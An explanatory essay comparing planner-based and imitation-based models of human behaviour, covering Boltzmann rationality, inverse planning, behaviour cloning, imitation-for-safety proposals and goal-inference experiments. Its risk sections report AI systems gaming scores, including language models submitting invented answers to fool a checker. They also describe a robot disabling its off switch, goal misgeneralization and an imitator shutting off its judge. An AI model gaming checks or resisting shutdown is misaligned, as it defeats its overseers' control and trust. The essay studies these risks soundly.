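# Do models of human behaviour that are built on planners inherit the risks of planners?

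## What are the two ways to model what a person will do?

A model of human behaviour takes a description of a situation and returns probabilities for what a person in it will do next. Self-driving cars use such models to anticipate other drivers, and cognitive scientists use them to explain how people make sense of one another. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) sorts most of these models into two families. Planner-based models assume that the person has a goal, compute a good way of reaching it, and add some randomness because people are rarely perfect. Imitators learn from recordings what people tend to do, without assuming a goal.

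The choice between them matters for safety. Researchers have long worried about machines that search for the best way to reach a goal, and copying people looked like a way to get useful behaviour without that search. But a model that predicts what a person will do by planning towards that person's goal also runs this kind of search. Whether the same worries apply depends on how the model works and how people use its predictions.

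### A walk to work

Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who walks to work each morning by one of three routes, A, B or C. A *state* is everything about the current situation that matters for the decision, such as which corner the walker has reached. An *action* is something the walker can do there, such as turning left. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, in this case one complete walk. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the walker has fixed habits, the policy puts nearly all the probability on one turn at each corner. A *reward function* expresses the goal in numbers, for example by subtracting a point for every minute on foot and adding a few points for arriving. A trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards along it, though many models give later rewards slightly less weight.

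The same terms can describe problems that don't involve streets. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applies them to golf. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and shot, and each shot adds one point to the score, which the golfer tries to keep low.

A *planner* is an algorithm that compares possible courses of action by their expected results and selects those that score best on a given goal. A planner looking for the best route could check all of them if there were only three, but a city has far too many. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains the classic shortcut, dynamic programming, which starts at the destination and works backwards. Each move carries a penalty, and the planner first computes the total penalty for finishing from the junctions next to the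 goal. Then it steps back one junction, adds the penalty for each possible move to the total for finishing from the junction it leads to, and keeps the lowest sum. In the textbook's worked example, three rounds of this find a path of three moves with a total of 19. Two more rounds find a path of five moves with a total of 18, which a rule of "fewest moves" would have missed. The result is a policy, which gives the best move from every point on the map and not just from the start.

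### Adding noise

A perfect planner would predict the best route with certainty, and the first morning the walker took another one it would be flatly wrong. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. In this model the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each option's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the model favours better options. For example, if route B is worth 10, route A 9 and route C 6, then at β = 1 the three exponentials are about 22,026, 8,103 and 403. Dividing each by their sum gives the middle column of probabilities below.

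| Route | Value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| A | 9 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| C | 6 | 0.33 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

At β = 0 the walker is equally likely to choose any route. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing route B approaches 1, so the walker behaves like a perfect planner in the limit. The probabilities depend only on differences in value. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 20 at β = 3. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of 10 means little without a fixed β.

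*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form from a person who settles for nearly the best option. The derivation fixes how far the person falls short of the best on average, then picks the probabilities that assume as little as possible beyond that (those with maximum entropy). The result is the Boltzmann formula, with a smaller β for a larger shortfall. For the three routes, the average shortfall is about 0.05 points at β = 3, about 0.32 at β = 1, and 1.67 for random choice. An older justification is that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer, an idea that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces to the psychologist Duncan Luce. The formula has this property, so if the council closes route C, B remains 2.7 times as likely as A at β = 1.

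The same formula has other names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies it with the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, with the Bradley–Terry model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's choices between pairs of outputs.

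A modeller still has to decide whether an option is a single action or a whole trajectory. If it is a single action, then at each corner the model scores every turn by the total reward that would follow if the walker made the best choices from then on, and applies the formula to those scores. Baker and colleagues do this. So does *Human irrationality* (2021), except that its scores allow for noisy choices later in the walk. If an option is a whole trajectory, the model applies the formula once, to complete walks.

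The two can give very different predictions. Suppose that all three routes are equally good, that A goes left from the front door, and that B and C go right along the same street before they split. With noise on single actions, the walker turns left half the time, so A gets 50% and B and C get 25% each. With noise on whole trajectories, each route gets a third. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example of this kind to argue for putting the noise on trajectories. They point out that noise on single actions makes a route less probable merely because it has forks along it, and that the best course of action may not be the most probable. For example, if B and C are worth 10 and A is worth 9.8, with β = 1, noise on single actions makes A the most probable route at 45%, although it is the worst of the three.

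It is less clear how much this matters for real predictions. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both versions to satellite-navigation records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested them on 7,403 held-out trips. Each version predicted the most likely route from a trip's start and end. The predicted route overlapped with the driver's real route for 78.8% of the distance under trajectory noise and 77.3% under action noise, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant, but most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning what drivers prefer, not from where the model places the noise.

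Trajectory noise also has a defect of its own. Because of Luce's property, it treats nearly identical paths as separate options, so having more ways to do something raises its probability. *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates this with a person about to pass on the left or on the right. With one equally good path on each side, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the first lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. Neither version of the model accounts for a person's habits, but Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution does so by putting the noise on whole policies.

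### From actions back to goals

So far the model has known where the walker is going. Often nobody does, and the interesting question runs the other way: given what the person did, what do they want? *Inverse planning* answers it by asking which goals would make a planner act as the person did. Baker and colleagues, who tested the idea against people's judgments of figures moving through mazes, write it as Bayes' rule:

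P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the person move. The term before it comes directly from the noisy planner.

Suppose the walker goes to the office on nine mornings out of ten and to a swimming pool on the tenth. The table gives the values of the routes for the office. For the pool, route C has a value of 9, B 6 and A 5. β is still 1. One morning a neighbour sees the walker set off along route C. A person going to the office would take that route with a probability of about 0.013, and a person going to the pool with a probability of about 0.94. Multiplying by the priors gives about 0.012 for the office and 0.094 for the pool. Dividing by their sum gives the pool a probability of 0.89, up from 0.1. If the walker had taken route B instead, the probability of the office would have been above 0.99.

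The result depends heavily on β. At β = 3, the model treats the walker as a careful optimizer who would almost never take C to the office, and the probability that the goal is the pool rises above 0.9999. At β = 0, actions carry no information about goals, and that probability stays at 0.1. An observer who overestimates the walker's rationality will therefore be too confident about their goal.

After inferring the goal, the model can predict what the person will do next. It runs the planner once for each possible goal and averages the predictions, weighting each by how probable that goal now is. Ziebart and colleagues did this for taxi trips with five possible destinations around the city. In one case a cab had headed west, a very inefficient start for any of the three eastern destinations, so the model gave those almost no probability. The route so far did not distinguish between the other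 two, so the model split the remaining probability mainly by how often drivers went to each.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning form of the same inference, and Baker and colleagues treat the two names as near-synonyms. It typically infers a reward function rather than one goal from a short list. Ziebart and colleagues, for instance, described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and looked for the weights that made the drivers' real routes most probable. These weights describe what the drivers cared about. Among other things, the model learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes with many short streets.

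Behaviour never determines a single reward function. A function that gives zero reward to everything makes every route optimal, so it fits any data but explains nothing. Less trivial functions can also fit the same data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that existing methods use an extra principle to choose among them. Some look for a reward function under which the person's behaviour earns much more reward than the alternatives. Others, including that of Ziebart and colleagues, look for probabilities that match the data while assuming as little else as possible.

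### Copying without a goal

An imitator needs none of this. The simplest way to train one is *behaviour cloning*, which means collecting pairs of situations and the actions people took in them, choosing a type of model (now usually a neural network), and adjusting it until it gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a network to label photographs. It involves neither specifying a reward function nor inferring one. Usage of the wider term "imitation learning" varies. The textbook includes inverse reinforcement learning in it, while *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) uses it only for methods that learn the policy directly.

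Suppose the walker took B on 72 of 100 recorded mornings, A on 27 and C on one. Cloning gives the probabilities 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, the same as the Boltzmann-rational model at β = 1, so the two models make the same predictions on an ordinary morning. If route B is closed, the planner-based model drops B, applies the formula to the remaining routes, and predicts A with probability 0.95. The imitator's training data includes no mornings with B closed, so its prediction depends on how the network happens to generalise to that case.

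This is why behaviour cloning needs data from the setting where people will use the model, and usually a lot of it. The problem is worse when the model acts on its own predictions for many steps, because a small mistake leads to a situation slightly outside the recordings, where the next mistake is more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, and concludes that a low error on recorded data does not guarantee success when the robot acts. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run ten times as long can have a hundred times the error. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the machine acts, an expert gives the right action for the situations it reached, and the machine trains again on the larger dataset. This helps, but it requires more data from the expert.

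Behaviour cloning includes no explicit account of what the actions were for. The textbook compares two robots that learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. The one that uses behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection. The one that uses inverse reinforcement learning may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply this at intersections the expert never saw. The distinction between the two families isn't perfectly sharp, however. Laidlaw and Dragan note that if the reward function is flexible enough, fitting it becomes equivalent to imitation and loses the advantage of needing little data.

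### What happens to the prediction

The dangers of a predictor depend on how its output is used as well as on how it works. In the mildest case, a person simply reads the output. For example, Ziebart and colleagues imagine a system that estimates which streets a driver will take and warns of traffic problems ahead. If the estimate is absurd, the driver can ignore it.

A machine can also carry out the prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan had a behaviour-cloned model control one of the two players in Overcooked, a video game in which the players cook and deliver soup together. At every step, the player did what the model predicted a person would do. In such a set-up, no person checks the prediction before the machine carries it out. If the model is planner-based, the machine is itself a noisy planner, pursuing whatever goal the modeller ascribed to the person.

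Finally, a separate planner can use the prediction to choose its own actions. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction; Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studies a simulated robot car that shares a road with a human driver. The car considers possible plans, uses a model to predict how the driver would respond to each, and picks the plan that scores highest on the car's own reward function given that response. Swamy and colleagues tried this with a neural network fitted to recorded driving and with a model that assumes the driver maximizes a reward. The car plans in both cases, so replacing a planner-based model of the driver with an imitator removes the search within the driver model but not the car's own search.

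Because the predicted response depends on the car's plan, the car can pick a move for its effect on the driver. In an earlier version of the study, the robot car's whole task was to get a human driver to move out of its way. The car's planner can also make the predictor less accurate, because optimizing against a fixed model steers the car into situations the model didn't learn from.

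## Which risks of planners was imitation meant to avoid?

People worry about planners for at least four reasons.

### Risk 1: search exploits an error in the stated goal

A planner pursues the goal as written. Suppose that in the walk to work each arrival earns five points and each minute on foot loses one. If stepping out of the workplace door and back in takes a minute and counts as another arrival, each such trip earns four points, and a good enough planner will have the walker repeat it all day.

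Something similar happened in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2016 experiment in which a program learned to play the game for points. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the experimenters assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored on average 20% higher than human players. In another case from the paper, the designers of a StarCraft II task rewarded a team of programs for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units had shields that grew back, so the team let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

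These programs used reinforcement learning, which tries out many behaviours and makes those that score well more likely, so they were not planners in the strict sense. But reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores best, and an error in the score misdirects it in the same way.

Language models do this too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which an unintended action earns a high score. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The checker tests only whether every answer is present and in the right format, so an invented answer passes. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was produced from the first, mainly through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model exploited the scoring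 more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was far larger on coding tasks (301%) than on the others (43%), perhaps because much of the training was on coding. The earlier models also exploited the scoring sometimes, so this training can't be the only cause.

### Risk 2: most goals make instrumental goals worth pursuing

An *instrumental goal* is something worth having because it helps with many different ends. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro and Bostrom as the idea's main advocates, and gives resources, information and open options as examples. The best-known illustration is Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

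Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 10 points, and that there is a 10% chance of someone switching the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 9. If it loses half a point by disabling the switch, the expected value is 9.5, so the planner chooses to disable it. Nobody included staying on in the goal, and the result would be the same for a robot that fetches tea. The planner would leave the switch alone if disabling it lost more than one point.

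Researchers disagree about how far this generalizes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of AI disempowering humanity need a strong version of the claim, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. The robot that protects its off switch to gain half a point illustrates only a much weaker version.

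### Risk 3: search finds effective actions that no person would take

A planner can surprise people even when its goal is exactly right. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was so odd that commentators took it for a mistake. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) explains that AlphaGo first learned which moves were plausible from the games of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it searched among the promising moves for the one most likely to win. Barbican Centre's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had already beaten, as saying that the program calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing move 37.

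An imitator that samples from those probabilities would play the move about once in ten thousand such positions. Search led AlphaGo to choose it. People do sometimes make moves this rare. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same odds, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

The same tendency appears in games with more obvious gambles than Go. Dharna and colleagues describe a poker program, Libratus, that would sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held one or two hundred dollars. A program for the board game Diplomacy once abandoned its entire homeland, later retook it, and finished in a very strong position. Dharna and colleagues suggest that experienced players keep a safety margin against bad outcomes, whereas programs that maximize average reward use that margin up. In Go, a strange move can at worst lose the game, but outside games the margin may be what prevents accidents,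 and nobody has experience of how an untried action goes wrong.

### Risk 4: a search process inside the system pursues ends of its own

Training is also a search for the internal settings that do best on the training objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model facing a wide variety of inputs may do better by planning than by memorizing an output for each. A model that plans in this way is called a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may differ from the training objective, because the two only have to agree on the training data. The standard example is evolution, which selected people for leaving offspring but produced people who use contraception.

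In real networks, the evidence for internal planning and the evidence for wrong goals come from separate experiments. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of search-like planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, although nobody had programmed a planner into it. Other experiments show networks learning the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which usually lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end. The simulated mouse in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) needed keys to open chests, and hoarded keys in levels with few chests. Neither behaviour requires internal planning. The coin agent, for example, could simply have had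 a habit of moving right, towards the end of the level.

Leaving out a programmed goal doesn't obviously remove this risk. *Deep Learning for Physicists* says that it can arise in next-word prediction, which is a form of imitation. Krueger, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, thinks that copying human decisions is especially likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. But Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject his argument and several others that such imitators could cause extinction.

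### The case for a copycat

Imitation is more common than the name suggests. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. In another essay on the website Arbital, *Against mimicry*, he considers the simplest way to use imitation for safety. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do if they were operating it by remote control, and does that. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would.

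Michael Cohen made a more ambitious proposal in the online post *Just Imitate Humans?*. He suggested putting a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them things, and recording what they type. The next step would be to find the policy that best explains the recordings, freeze it, and run many copies of it much faster than the speed of human thought. Cohen asked whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly superhuman AI. He thought running them would be safe if there were enough recordings.

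The reasoning behind both proposals comes down to one inequality. Suppose that for some number c, every possible event satisfies

P(event, if the imitator acts) ≤ c × P(event, if the person acts)

A disaster is an event, so it is at most c times as likely with the imitator as with the person. If the person would cause a disaster on one day in a million and c is 10, the imitator will cause one on at most one day in 100,000. Anything the person would never bring about has probability zero for the imitator too. This bound holds without a list of possible disasters or a definition of what people value.

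If c is close to 1, the inequality covers all four risks, because it restricts what the machine does regardless of how it decides. The imitator would circle the lagoon or disable its off switch about as rarely as a person would. Even a hidden planner with strange goals could act on them only as often as the inequality allows. A planner has no such limit. AlphaGo, for example, was about 10,000 times as likely as a human player to make its 37th move.

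But a small c is hard to achieve, because the inequality has to hold for whole courses of events. Suppose the imitator is at most 1% more likely than the person to take any given action. These factors multiply, so c may have to be about 2.7 after 100 actions and about 21,000 after 1,000. A small c is also hard to check, because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and a mesa-optimizer may behave well in exactly those.

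The bound also depends on the person being safe. One commenter on Cohen's post objected that people are reasonably benign when they have little power over others, but often become less so when they gain it. The bound also weakens as the number of copies grows. If Cohen's plan used 100,000 copies, each with at most a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster on a given day, the bound would allow an average of up to one disaster a day.

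### What has been proved

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a weaker version of the bound for an unusually cautious imitator. The imitator starts with many candidate models of the person and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act. Before each action, it assigns each option the lowest probability that any of the most probable models assigns it. These probabilities often add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

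For example, suppose two candidates are in the lead. One gives the walker a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator turns left 60% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the person 10% of the time. If either candidate is the true one, the imitator itself chooses each turn no more often than the person would. Including the person's choices when asked, each turn is at most 1.1 times as likely as it would be with the person alone. As the candidates come to agree, the imitator asks less often and this factor approaches 1.

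Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

The theorem guarantees much less than this, because it doesn't give a fixed c. As an event's probability with the person goes to zero, its probability with the imitator does too, but the guaranteed decline can be extremely slow because it depends on the logarithm of the person's probability. With the settings from the travel example, the upper limit is below 1 only for events whose probability with the person is under e^(−10^17), so the good results there don't come from the guarantee.

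The theorem also assumes that the true model of the person is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many contexts. The person has to remain available for questions, and an action has to have the same effects no matter who chose it. The designers must also set the cut-off for leading candidates low enough to include the true model, so they have to estimate the initial probability of a model they can't identify.

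### The robot that always fails

Christiano thought the copycat idea was more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed. Machines can be better than people at many things and still be unable to do something exactly as a person does. In his example, a person training a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person.

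Which behaviour is the best imitation? One common measure is the *KL divergence*, which shows how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(robot‖person) = sum over outcomes of robot's probability × ln(robot's probability ÷ person's probability)

If the robot always fails, the sum has one term, 1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot ever stacks slowly, which the person never does, the sum includes a division by zero and the divergence is infinite.

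| Robot's behaviour | KL(robot‖person) | Chance of matching the person on a given trial |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 nats | 5% |
| Fails 99% of the time, stacks slowly 1% | infinite | 4.95% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 0% |

So the best mimic is a robot that never stacks anything. It also satisfies the safety inequality with c = 20, since it is 20 times as likely to fail as the person is. The useful robot violates the inequality for every c. As Christiano points out, the user here wants the robot to do something the user never does, so "never does anything you wouldn't do" is the wrong guarantee to ask for.

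The problem remains if the person took ten seconds once in a million trials rather than never. A robot that always stacked slowly would then have a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, which is still much higher than that of a robot that failed every time.

This doesn't depend on the direction of the divergence either. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that behaviour cloning minimizes KL(person‖imitator), which is weighted by the person's probabilities. This divergence is infinite for every robot in the example, because none of them ever stacks in three seconds, so it can't rank them. If the robot did stack that fast by fluke once in a million trials, the divergence would be finite, but it would be lowest when the robot failed on all the other trials, because slow stacking still matches nothing the person does.

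The choice of direction does matter in other cases. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If an imitator is too simple to represent both routes, training it with the expert's probabilities as weights makes it average them and drive into the obstacle. Training it with its own probabilities as weights makes it settle on one side. In the block example, the option it settles on is failure.

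A similar problem arises when the limits are in the model rather than in a robot's arm. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied behaviour cloning when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. If the learner can represent it, the error over a whole sequence need not grow with the sequence's length. Otherwise, cloning can choose a policy whose error grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though a better one was available, and in the worst case it learns nothing useful.

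Cohen, replying to Christiano in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, accepted that an imitator could fail in this way if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction badly. But he expected it to learn every human ability that it could, and dismissed the complaint that we would rather it just solved the task as "just a wish for safe AGI". This reply works fairly well for his own proposal, because copies that type at a keyboard can physically produce any text that a person can. But they may be unable to predict a person's best ideas, and then the result depends on the kind of approximation that Cohen set aside.

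### Back to maximization

Christiano concluded that the most obvious response is to use maximization even when the aim is to imitate. One way is to maximize a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The other is inverse reinforcement learning, which would infer from the 95% of successes that the person wants the blocks stacked, and then look for a way to stack them. A robot built like this would stack slowly. It would also be a planner, and somebody else would have to get its goal right, which was the source of risk 1. Christiano called this response sensible, and the only one that "we really understand at the moment", but he still hoped to avoid the problems of maximization.

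Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't always avoid the problem. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, discusses a method by Abbeel and Ng that repeatedly finds a reward function separating the expert's behaviour from the machine's, then trains the machine to do well on it. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star that the machine can't learn to reach. The method may reward collecting stars because that distinguishes the human from the machine. The machine then tries to collect stars and may end up with very few points, although it could have scored as well as the person by other means.

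Christiano's alternative was to have the person make imitation easier. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a person called Hugh performs the task while trying to look like the machine, Arthur. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, and a second machine, Eva, tries to tell them apart. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then copy a successful attempt. However, Arthur learns only what both can do without Eva being able to tell them apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can teach the other to move. Christiano offers the reassurance that Arthur never optimizes for effects in the outside world, because all of that optimization happens in Hugh's decisions.

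Cohen thought this sounded like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than plain imitation. He also suggested that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world and shut Eva off. He withdrew this second point for current systems like Arthur, which don't represent their judge as a part of the world they could affect.

Even the copycat may contain a planner. *Against mimicry* considers the objection that predicting people is a very roundabout way to solve the problems they solve. Christiano replies that a predictor can use other AI techniques as tools, and that "a planning algorithm might help" it predict which plan a person will follow. The copycat argument allows this because its inequality concerns only what the imitator does. A predictor that contains a planner can satisfy the inequality as well as any other if its probabilities stay close to the person's. Where they don't,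 it may make the same kinds of mistakes as a planner.

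## What does research on inverse planning show about people?

A predictor built on a planner will stay closer to a person's behaviour if the person plans. Inverse planning models match people's judgments about what somebody else was trying to do very well. This shows how people explain actions, which may differ from how they choose them, so it doesn't prove that people plan.

### A mouse, some aliens and four models

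In an early experiment, reported in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed 16 people animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese through a box with one internal wall. The mouse started from a different place each time. The researchers told the viewers that the mouse had learned to take a fairly direct path. This was true in one condition, but in the other the mouse always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After each run, the viewers rated whether the mouse would go directly or by way of that spot from a new starting point.

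The first run was the same in both conditions, and after it the viewers expected the direct path. In the second condition, each further run made them more confident of the detour. Bayes' rule predicts this if a simple goal ("get to the cheese") is more probable at first but a complex one ("get to the cheese by way of the middle") makes the observed runs more probable. The test was weak, though, because it produced eight average ratings and the researchers fitted a curve with two adjustable parameters to turn the model's output into ratings.

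In a more demanding 2009 study by Baker and colleagues, participants watched "aliens", drawn as small circles, move across a 17-by-9 grid with a wall in the way and three possible goals marked A, B and C. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway and 16 people rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal. The 99 displays differed in the position of C, the path, the timing of the pause, and whether the wall had a gap. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point, much as in the mouse experiment.

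Baker and colleagues compared four models. Three contain a noisy planner that is penalised for distance travelled until it reaches its goal, and they differ in the kind of goal the alien can have. The fourth is a simple heuristic in which the alien's goal is whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments, corrected for the flexibility of the more complex models.

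| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did nearly as well as the best planner in the first experiment, because all four models gave similar answers for most displays. Their answers differed when the wall had a gap. Suppose an alien walks round the wall when the gap was a quicker way to B. Its latest step may be equally good for A and B, so the heuristic rates them about equally. A planner-based model counts the detour against B, since an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. People also counted it against B, and rated A nearly twice as likely.

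No single model matched people best in every experiment. In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers changed along it. In the third, the changing-goal model treated each detour as a random change of mind, so it couldn't learn that the alien always passed through the same spot. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen. In each experiment, the model that best matched people also made the displays most probable. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows how much the results depend on the choice of goals. As Baker and colleagues point out, a planner with enough subgoals can fit any path.

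### What the fitted β means

The best value of the rationality parameter, β, also varied. In the first experiment it was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2.0 for the changing-goal model. In the second it was 0.5 for the changing-goal model, and in the third it was 5.0 for the subgoal model. If one move has an expected cost one unit higher than another, the better move is about 1.6 times as likely at β = 0.5, 7.4 times at β = 2 and 148 times at β = 5.

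These numbers describe how much noise an observer seems to expect from an alien, not how rational people are, and they depend on which goals the model allows. The fixed-goal model needs a low β because it treats every detour as noise. A model that allows for changes of mind can explain some of the detours, so it needs less noise.

The data also leave β rather uncertain. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier report of the first two experiments, tested six values of β from 0.25 to 4. In one version of the changing-goal model, the correlation with people's judgments of the current goal stayed between 0.92 and 0.98 across all six values. A sixteenfold change in β barely affected the fit, although it would greatly change the probability the model assigns to a bad move.

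### Observers and actors

The researchers made up the aliens' paths, choosing a destination for each and a way past the wall, so the experiments couldn't show that people plan when they act. The core assumption of Baker and colleagues' 2007 paper is that "human observers represent other agents as rational planners", and the high correlations support this claim about observers.

The tendency appears early in life. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which Gergely, Csibra and others showed infants a coloured circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. The researchers then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, if the circle still took the curved path than if it went straight. Infants who had only seen it jump with nothing in its way looked equally long at both. The first group seemed to expect the circle to move efficiently,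 even though a circle has no plans.

Observers can share a theory that is wrong. Baker and colleagues compare this to intuitive physics, where people's mental models are sometimes simpler than the world. Some people expect an object to keep moving in a curve when no force acts on it. A model of that belief would predict their answers well but the object's path badly. Similarly, a planner could be an excellent model of how people interpret someone's walk to work but a poor model of how that person behaves. Baker and colleagues think people may be close to optimal at finding their way around, but they left the question of how well intuitive theories match real behaviour to future research.

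Some psychologists believe that people understand others by simulation, running their own planning machinery with somebody else's goal. If so, a model that matches observers' judgments would also be evidence about how those observers plan their own actions. The rival view is that people apply a theory of how agents behave, which need not resemble their own decision-making. The models in the 2009 study are compatible with either view. Baker and colleagues proposed to test which is right by measuring how observers plan in some setting, then checking whether the same planner, run in reverse, predicts how they interpret other people in that setting.

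### Playing a game for the first time

Better evidence about actors comes from people making their own choices. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Most were variations on noughts and crosses, with different boards and rules. In one, the first player to get three in a row loses.

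Collins and colleagues' model, the "Intuitive Gamer", is a very limited planner. It looks one move ahead, scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and chooses with Boltzmann noise. They compared it with an "Expert Gamer", which searches about five moves ahead and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way, and with a player that moves at random.

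In the direct test, which the study's preprint describes in more detail (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 302 people played one another at 40 of the new games and at noughts and crosses, with one round of each game per person. The shallow planner best predicted the 9,892 moves they made. On average (a geometric mean), it gave the move that the person made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper planner did, and about twice the probability that random play did. The deeper planner therefore gave those moves only about 1.2 times the probability that random play did.

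When the researchers fitted a mixture of the three models to each person's moves, the shallow planner accounted for more than half of the mixture for 243 of the 302 players. It fitted less well on noughts and crosses, where few people are novices, and on some unusual games, such as those in which completing a row loses. Deeper versions of the planner also fitted about as well as the shallow one towards the end of games. Collins and colleagues suggest that some people may think harder by then, or find it easier to look ahead when fewer moves remain.

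The Expert Gamer differs from the Intuitive Gamer in how it scores positions as well as in how far it looks ahead, so its poor results can't all be due to depth. And a twofold advantage over random play is modest. Some of what the model treats as noise may be real randomness, but some may come from habits or ideas that it leaves out.

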